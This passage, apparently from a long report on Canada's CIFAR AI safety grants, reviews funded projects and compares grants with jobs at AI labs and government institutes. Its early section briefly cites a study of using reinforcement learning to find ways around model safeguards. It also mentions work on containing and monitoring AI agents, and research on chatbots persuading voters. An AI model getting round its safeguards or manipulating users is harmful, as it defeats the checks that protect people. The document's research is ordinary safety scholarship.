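The speed is impressive, but the labels give some reason for caution. Other AI models wrote all of them. When team members checked a sample without seeing those labels, the labels matched the human majority on 61 of 69 usable items (88 percent). "Not applicable" also covers both irrelevant rules, which an auditor can ignore, and relevant rules that the checker cannot judge from the text, which an auditor may need to investigate.

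The project's original aim was broader than what has been built so far. In June 2025 Brooks described a system that could extract formal rules from something like a training manual, and eventually a way to distribute the governance of AI agents. Pitis and colleagues have built the part that checks rules. They translated rules into questions in three test settings, but left a general, validated method for future work. This is still a good return on $100,000, assuming the grant paid for much of it.

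*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) also acknowledges the programme's support. It studies how reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, can help find ways around a model's safeguards. Toronto researchers wrote late-2026 guidance for CAISI on containing AI agents, but it is unclear whether the programme also paid for that work.

### CIPHER: from grant to start-up

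CIPHER scans foreign media sites for dubious claims about Canada and passes them to a human fact-checker. The project launched in about 2023, two years before the Catalyst award, according to *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026), a Canadian Press story in the Calgary Journal. The Kyiv Independent's *Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe* gives a similar date but places the start within CIFAR's safety programme, which did not yet exist.

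The grant's main objective was to build and rigorously evaluate a proof of concept that could detect Russian influence operations in text and images, according to the University of Maryland's *New grant with Cody Buntain, CAIDAC*.

CIPHER is now a working tool. Marcus Kolga, who runs the monitoring group DisinfoWatch, told The Kyiv Independent that an analysis that used to take half a day to a day now takes a few hours, and he called the results "scarily accurate". His testimony is useful because he does this work himself, but he is also close to the project, having worked with McQuinn on the 2023 report that led to CIPHER, and he helps review its output. A proper evaluation would need to measure how many campaigns the tool misses and how many innocent posts it flags.

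In October 2025, four months after CIFAR announced the grant, McQuinn, Taylor and Cody Buntain of the University of Maryland founded a company, Cipher AI. BetaKit's *Meet the AI company tracking the foreign actors stoking Alberta separatism* describes the company's first commercial report, published with DisinfoWatch in May 2026. The report concluded that Russian and American sources were exploiting Alberta's separatist movement, but that disinformation had not created it. McQuinn said most of the disinformation about Alberta now came from the United States. The tool's scope seems to have grown quickly, since in February it had analysed only Russian campaigns.

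Whether a company should run CIPHER is debatable. Clifton van der Linden, a political scientist at McMaster University whose lab is building its own disinformation detector, told BetaKit that he worried about profit-motivated or government-influenced firms setting the criteria for what counts as false. The move also fits poorly with the programme's general plan to make results open source, since BetaKit describes Cipher AI's language models as proprietary. The grant-funded code could still be open, and a company may keep the tool running longer than a one-year grant could. But if CIFAR wants to claim CIPHER as a public benefit, it should say which parts the public can use.

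The announced plan was to deploy CIPHER through a global network of civil society groups. So far DisinfoWatch is the only named user, and McQuinn says the company is exploring pilot projects with governments and businesses.

### Spotting fake evidence in court

The courts Network wants to build a free, open-source tool that helps judges, court staff and people without lawyers spot AI-generated evidence. In March 2026, four months after its launch, the Network was still assembling training data. Wilbur (2026), in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, reported that the team was pairing real documents and images with closely matched fakes to train models to tell them apart. The team planned to add audio later and to hold contests in which outsiders try to get forgeries past the system. The tool is meant to give a confidence score and reasons, such as odd shadows or an inconsistent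 time stamp.

The Network has also gained a member since CIFAR announced the award. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* now lists Mathias Lécuyer, who sat on the programme's Research Council in 2025.

A separate study from Montréal, *Can You Trust What You See?*, suggests how hard the task will be. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and used six image generators to make 1,200 matching fakes. The 136 lay participants were right 64.8 percent of the time overall, but did no better than chance on fakes from the two strongest generators.

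Four general-purpose AI models had the opposite problem. They never called a real photo fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 percent of the fakes from one leading generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If a court received 1,000 photos, including 100 fakes from that generator, a model with this record would flag about six of the fakes and pass the other 94 along with the 900 real photos. A flag would be strong evidence that a photo was fake. A pass would be very weak evidence that it was real, because it would lower the chance of a fake only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent.

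A purpose-built detector may do much better than these general models, and the Network's matched pairs are a sensible way to train one. The Network's tool will need to make clear that "no problem found" does not mean "authentic". Tan and colleagues also found that people and models tended to make different mistakes, which supports the Network's plan to assist human judgment rather than replace it.

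The two teams differ somewhat on provenance records, which are attached to a file and describe its origin. Tan and colleagues see them as a necessary part of the solution. Grossman told Wilbur that people can strip watermarks from fakes or add them to real files, and that a universal standard would take years to roll out.

### Failures too rare to see

Jiang's project concerns failures so rare that ordinary testing will probably miss them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* on each independent test. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in a million, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent when *p* is exactly one in a million:

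(1 − 0.000001)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3.0 million.

So a developer would need about three million tests without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Slightly reworded versions of the same prompt don't count as independent tests, which makes the real task harder. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would fail about 100 times daily.

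Brooks wrote that Jiang will apply standard statistical tools for rare events, which researchers seldom use on language models. CIFAR has not said which ones, but a method called multilevel splitting shows why the idea is promising. It breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps, so a tester can estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results. For example, a one-in-a-million failure might require six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. In the ideal case, 1,000 tests per step, or 6,000 in all, would estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of about 23 percent. Direct testing would need more than 18 million tests for the same precision.

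The hard part is finding the steps. An engineer can measure how close a bridge is to collapse, but it is much less obvious how to do the same for a polite answer and a dangerous one. The result also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test, and attackers who search for a weakness will find it more often than ordinary users will by chance. If Jiang can solve even part of this, regulators and developers could set failure limits that they can test, which makes this one of the more valuable ideas on the list.

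### Hidden reasons

Bengio's project starts from the fact that language models learn to imitate what people write, even when it is mistaken or dishonest. He wants to train AI to infer the unstated, or "latent", reasons behind a statement. If someone writes that a supplement cured their cold, the supplement may have worked, the cold may have gone away by itself, or the seller may have paid for the post.

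The method uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce many possible explanations, each roughly in proportion to its score. An ordinary system that looks for the single best explanation could ignore another that is nearly as likely. The eventual goal is a guardrail that monitors AI agents and could block an action if any reasonably likely explanation pointed to serious harm.

CIFAR has so far described only the aim of the project funded by this $100,000 grant. Ottawa's $150 million for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is 1,500 times as large, so any later success will be little evidence of what the programme's grant achieved.

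### Talking to the same chatbot again

Sevi's project is a better example of what a small grant can do for a social scientist. Earlier studies have found that a single conversation with a chatbot can change someone's political views. Sevi and Mekik will use a multi-round survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of voters to study what happens when people return to the same chatbot.

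Davidson said they want to separate two effects. People may trust a chatbot more as it becomes familiar, or the chatbot may become more persuasive because it uses what they told it earlier. A clean test needs at least three groups: people who have one conversation, people who have several with a chatbot that remembers nothing, and people who have several with one that remembers. The gap between the first two groups measures the effect of repetition, and the gap between the last two measures the effect of personalisation.

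Dropouts could bias the comparison. If those who dislike the chatbot leave after the first round, the remaining participants will look easier to persuade than voters in general. The team can limit this by paying people to finish and including the dropouts in its analysis. If the project runs for the full two years, results may not arrive until 2028.

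## How a grant compares with a job at a lab or a government institute

A programme grant pays for a project, and the researcher must already have a university post or find a professor who will hire them. AI companies and government institutes hire people directly, pay them a salary and decide much of what they work on. A professor weighing a grant against a job offer is comparing the professorship with the job, since the grant only adds some research money.

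### Whether a grant can pay the professor

A Catalyst grant from CIFAR probably does not cover a professor's own salary. The October 2025 terms cover salaries for "researchers, technicians, and support staff", without listing or excluding the principal investigator. The *Tri-Agency Guide on Financial Administration (TAGFA) Summary of Eligible Expenses*, which covers Canada's three main federal granting agencies, lists pay for grant recipients as ineligible. CIFAR is not one of those agencies and can set its own rule, but a professor should budget nothing for their own salary unless CIFAR agrees in writing.

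It is less clear whether Solution Network members can take the money as personal pay. CIFAR's general terms give each co-director $60,000 a year and each other core member $25,000, plus up to $60,000 a year for the team's solution. Memorial University's notice of the 2026 call refers to "stipends" for members, which sounds like personal pay, but neither document specifies whether a professor may keep the money or must spend it on research. The amounts are large enough that it is worth asking before applying.

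### The routes side by side

The British employment terms below come mainly from the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement that closed in June 2026, and from its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The American pay figures come from NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the US Center here), which its jobs page now abbreviates as CAISSI.

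This section uses Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, to represent the frontier companies because it hires in Canada. Cohere advertised a remote research post in July (Cohere, 2026) and a hybrid one in Toronto (Cohere, *Senior Research Scientist, Model Evaluation*, 2026).

| Route | Pay | Length | Citizenship or residence | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme grant | Probably nothing on top of the university salary | One or two years | Catalyst leads need a Canadian faculty post | Normal university load |
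| Postdoc on a funded project | Varies; $85,000 in one well-paid Toronto fellowship | Until the grant ends, at most | Right to work in Canada | Varies |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | Unknown | Almost any nationality for technical jobs, but vetting can require UK residence | None |
| US Center | US$121,785–$197,200 | Unknown | US citizens only | None |
| Frontier company (Cohere) | Unknown | Unknown | Jobs located in Canada; other rules unknown | None |
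| LawZero, Montréal | Unknown; a job board shows $80,000–$120,000 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The research conditions differ just as much.

| Route | Computing | Access to unreleased models | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme grant | At most $14,000 a year on an October 2025 Catalyst grant; extra for Alignment Project winners | None promised | Strong; results are generally public |
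| Postdoc on a funded project | Whatever the project and university have | None promised | Strong, as for the grant |
| UK AI Security Institute | "Ample" | Yes, from several companies | Publishing is part of the job, but the material can be sensitive |
| US Center | Unknown | Yes, when companies volunteer them | Some teams publish papers |
| Frontier company (Cohere) | Unknown | Probably its own | Unknown |
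| LawZero, Montréal | Unknown | Probably its own | Unknown |

The British salary range is wide, but the institute expected to fill the June post at £85,000 to £95,000, or $153,000 to $171,000 at about $1.80 to the pound.

The pension is harder to value. The June advertisement offers a contribution of 28.97 percent of base salary. For someone on £85,000, roughly half of that pay is a "technical allowance" and not base salary, so the contribution would be about £12,800 a year. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* instead gives a contribution of £24,624 on the same pay. A candidate should ask which figure applies.

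Visa sponsorship also varies by post. The careers page offers it for technical jobs, but the *Research Scientist, AISI* campaign did not, and it required Canadians, as Commonwealth citizens, to have the right to work in Britain already. Some posts need a security check that usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence. A Canadian should therefore check the conditions of each advertisement before applying. A recent version of the careers page listed no open technical roles.

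The US Center is closed to most Canadians because NIST requires US citizenship and normally expects staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Dual citizens may be able to join it more quickly than most government bodies, because NIST has used direct-hire authority to fill a technical post on the Center's Frontier Assessment team. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest-researcher arrangements, but it is unclear whether a Canadian could get one.

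The biggest research advantage of the government institutes is access to unreleased models, which a Catalyst grant can't provide. The British Model Transparency team, for example, can compare the written reasoning of models from several companies and review a company's safety case before the company releases a model.

### Other ways to do this work in Canada

For a professor, becoming a Canada CIFAR AI Chair is usually better than winning a Catalyst grant. The Logic reported that the positions have five-year terms and help institutes and universities pay for faculty and their labs. The June 2026 strategy included a promise to increase the number of Chairs from 130 to nearly 200, but The Logic had already counted 143 in May, and McGill University reported six more appointments in November. Depending on the starting count, roughly 50 to 65 places remain, not including any that open up when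 Chairs leave. The positions cover all of AI, so safety researchers will compete with people who work on robotics or medicine. However, one of the new Chairs reported in November, AJung Moon, develops safety evaluations for robots.

Another option for Canadians working abroad is the Canada Impact+ Research Chairs program, which has $1 billion over 12 years to attract international and expatriate researchers and pays for both salaries and infrastructure (CFI, 2026). It is not aimed at professors already settled in Canada.

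LawZero may now be the best-funded place in Canada to do technical safety research as an employee. Yoon reported that Germany is contributing €100 million on top of Ottawa's $150 million, roughly doubling the public money. LawZero's *ML Research Scientist* position is a full-time job for someone with experience. The only published salary range comes from a job board's copy of LawZero's *AI Safety Research Scientist (ML focus)* posting, and may be the board's own estimate.

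In its *Legal Counsel* job posting, LawZero offers 20 days of vacation, a retirement contribution of 4 percent of salary, and a further 8 percent that the employee can take as savings or bonus. On a salary of $100,000, those two payments would add $12,000. LawZero employees have less choice of subject than grant holders, since LawZero exists to pursue Yoshua Bengio's plan for AI that tries to understand the world without acting in it. Someone who doubts that plan would be happier with a grant.

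Most jobs inside CAISI are at the National Research Council (NRC), including the two posts at its new evaluation lab. NRC's *Research Officer, Design, Integration and Control of Mobile Robotic Systems* is the nearest published guide to research pay there. It gives a scale of $64,739 to $183,010, from new graduates to world experts. The lab's posts have different job classifications, so their pay may differ.

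The Mathematical AI Safety Institute will operate in the San Francisco Bay Area and start its first full research semester in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Its co-founder and scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. The institute plans to hold seminars and working groups like those of a mathematics department, and to skip peer review when it would slow down a useful idea. This could suit a mathematician who wants to change fields quickly, but pay, visas and the number of posts are unknown.

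### What the partnership with Britain offers

Canada and Britain renewed their AI security partnership on October 13, 2026, but it does not yet give researchers a new way to move between the two countries. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) says only that the two countries will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and does not mention joint funding. A professor cannot yet count on an exchange for a sabbatical. Any exchanges would probably start with employees of the two governments' institutes, which slightly favours a job at the NRC.

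### Whether small grants can matter

The main objection to the programme is that its grants are tiny beside what companies spend. In early 2025, Lowey reported that Amazon expected capital spending to average about US$25 billion a quarter that year, mostly for AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend the equivalent of the programme's entire $27 million in less than two hours.

This comparison is a bit unfair, because most of Amazon's money goes to data centres and very little to making AI safer. But it shows why academics can't study AI by building their own versions of the leading models. Catherine Régis, the programme's co-director, conceded that the gap was a challenge without easy solutions, but said Canada and other countries still need independent, public research because otherwise the gap will keep growing.

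Her argument is strongest where companies have little reason to do the research or a reason to hide the results. A company might study whether returning users find its chatbot more persuasive, but it might not publish what it finds. Courts also need someone other than the makers of image generators to tell them how often fake photos go undetected.

Computing is the more practical problem. Nicolas Papernot, the other co-director, said at the same February 2025 webinar that Ottawa's $2 billion computing commitment "is really just keeping us afloat", meaning that it gave academics just enough to make their research possible.

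Not much has changed for someone starting a grant now. In its strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promises a public supercomputer for researchers and smaller businesses by 2031. A two-year project that starts in 2027 will end before that machine is due. The department also promises to keep delivering "more than $2 billion in existing investments", which appears to be largely the money Papernot was talking about.

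A researcher with an October Catalyst grant can spend $14,000 a year of it on computing. If a data-centre chip costs $4 an hour to rent, that buys 3,500 hours, or eight chips running for about 18 days. This is enough to run many tests on existing models or adapt a small one, but far too little to train a leading model. The Alignment Project is the exception, because its cloud credits were meant for experiments that CIFAR described as "beyond typical academic reach".

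Some good safety research fits within these limits. Sheila McIlraith's rule checker is a small model, and Bei Jiang's work on rare failures depends more on statistics than on computing power. Papernot also suggested funding research that makes outside audits cheaper, for example by using cryptography to shift the cost of testing to the developer. In principle, a company could run a test on its own machines and produce a mathematical proof of the result that a regulator can check with little computation.

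A researcher who needs to train very large models or see them before release needs a job at a company or a government institute, or a formal partnership with one. A grant is much better suited to research on law, public opinion, statistics or openly available models, where a researcher with a good idea and one capable postdoc can achieve a lot.

### A doctoral student in machine learning

A Canadian student two years from finishing a doctorate in AI safety can't lead a Catalyst Project. The student's realistic choices are to work on a professor's grant, take a short fellowship or apply for a job.

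The student's best plan is probably to do a fellowship while finishing the doctorate. MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, will run its next programme from January 19 to April 10, 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. It pays US$6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Technical fellows can also spend up to US$16,000 a month on computing, which is more than a $70,000 Catalyst grant allows for computing in a year. Applications closed in September, so the student would have to wait for a later round. The student should also check with the university about taking leave.

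The fellowship would also help applicants to the British institute, which lists MATS as a useful signal in its June advertisement for a research scientist. The institute asks for visible, high-quality work but does not list a doctorate as a requirement. Cohere requires a doctorate for its remote research job but not for its model-evaluation job.

A doctoral student who is offered a job and a visa by the British institute before finishing has good reason to accept if the thesis depends on reasoning records that only companies and governments can access. If openly available models are good enough for the thesis, finishing the PhD first leaves the student more options. A postdoc on a programme grant then makes sense if the project has at least a year left, because joining a one-year grant six months late would mean looking for another job almost immediately.

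### A law professor with no technical partner

A law professor who wants to study who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm is close to the ideal applicant for the programme. Law professors could lead projects in the October 2025 call, the work needs little computing, and the professor keeps a permanent job.

The professor still needs a partner and can ask CIFAR for an introduction now, before a new call opens. A computer scientist who builds AI agents would be more useful than a famous one who has no time. The courts Network is an encouraging example, as a lawyer, Maura Grossman, and a computer scientist, Ebrahim Bagheri, direct it together.

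The alternatives are less attractive. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) offers remote research fellowships at $100,000 to $154,000, apparently in US dollars. But its three research directions are US law and policy, EU law, and "Legal Frontiers", so a project about Canadian liability law might not fit. LawZero's legal job is mainly contracts, compliance and governance. It is for someone with two to five years of practice, who must belong to the Québec bar and speak English and French.

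The professor should take the grant route unless they want to stop teaching or work mainly on American or European law. The main risk is that CIFAR won't open another call for social scientists soon. If it hasn't opened one by the end of 2027, the professor should apply to an ordinary research funder instead.

### An assistant professor with a lab offer

The decision is hardest for an assistant professor of machine learning who has an offer from a frontier company in San Francisco. A grant can't match the salary. If the professor earns $150,000 and the company offers the equivalent of $400,000, the difference is $250,000 a year, well above the $140,000 maximum for a whole Catalyst Project. These salaries are examples, but California requires most employers to list a pay range in job advertisements, so the professor can check what similar jobs pay.

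Before comparing anything else, the professor should ask the university for a leave of one or two years. This makes the decision much less risky, because the professor can see whether the company lets its safety staff do useful work and come back if it doesn't. Leave may not end the connection with the programme either. Gillian Hadfield won a Catalyst Project while at Johns Hopkins on leave from the University of Toronto, though leave at a company could raise different questions about conflicts of interest. The professor could also join a Solution Network from the company.

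The professor should then get the company to state in writing what the job is, which models the team can examine, and who can block a paper. A job testing unreleased models and publishing the methods is worth a lot to a safety researcher, much more than one that might move to product work after the next reorganisation, whatever its title.

A professor who can get leave and good terms should probably take the job. Without leave, the choice depends on the research. A professor who studies open models and has several students midway through their degrees has good reasons to stay, especially if a National AI Institute is willing to support the professor for a Chair. But someone whose best questions require the newest models will struggle to answer them on $14,000 of computing a year, and should take the job even if it means giving up the professorship. Impact+ might offer a way back later, but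 it was designed for today's expatriates and may have no places left when the professor wants to return.
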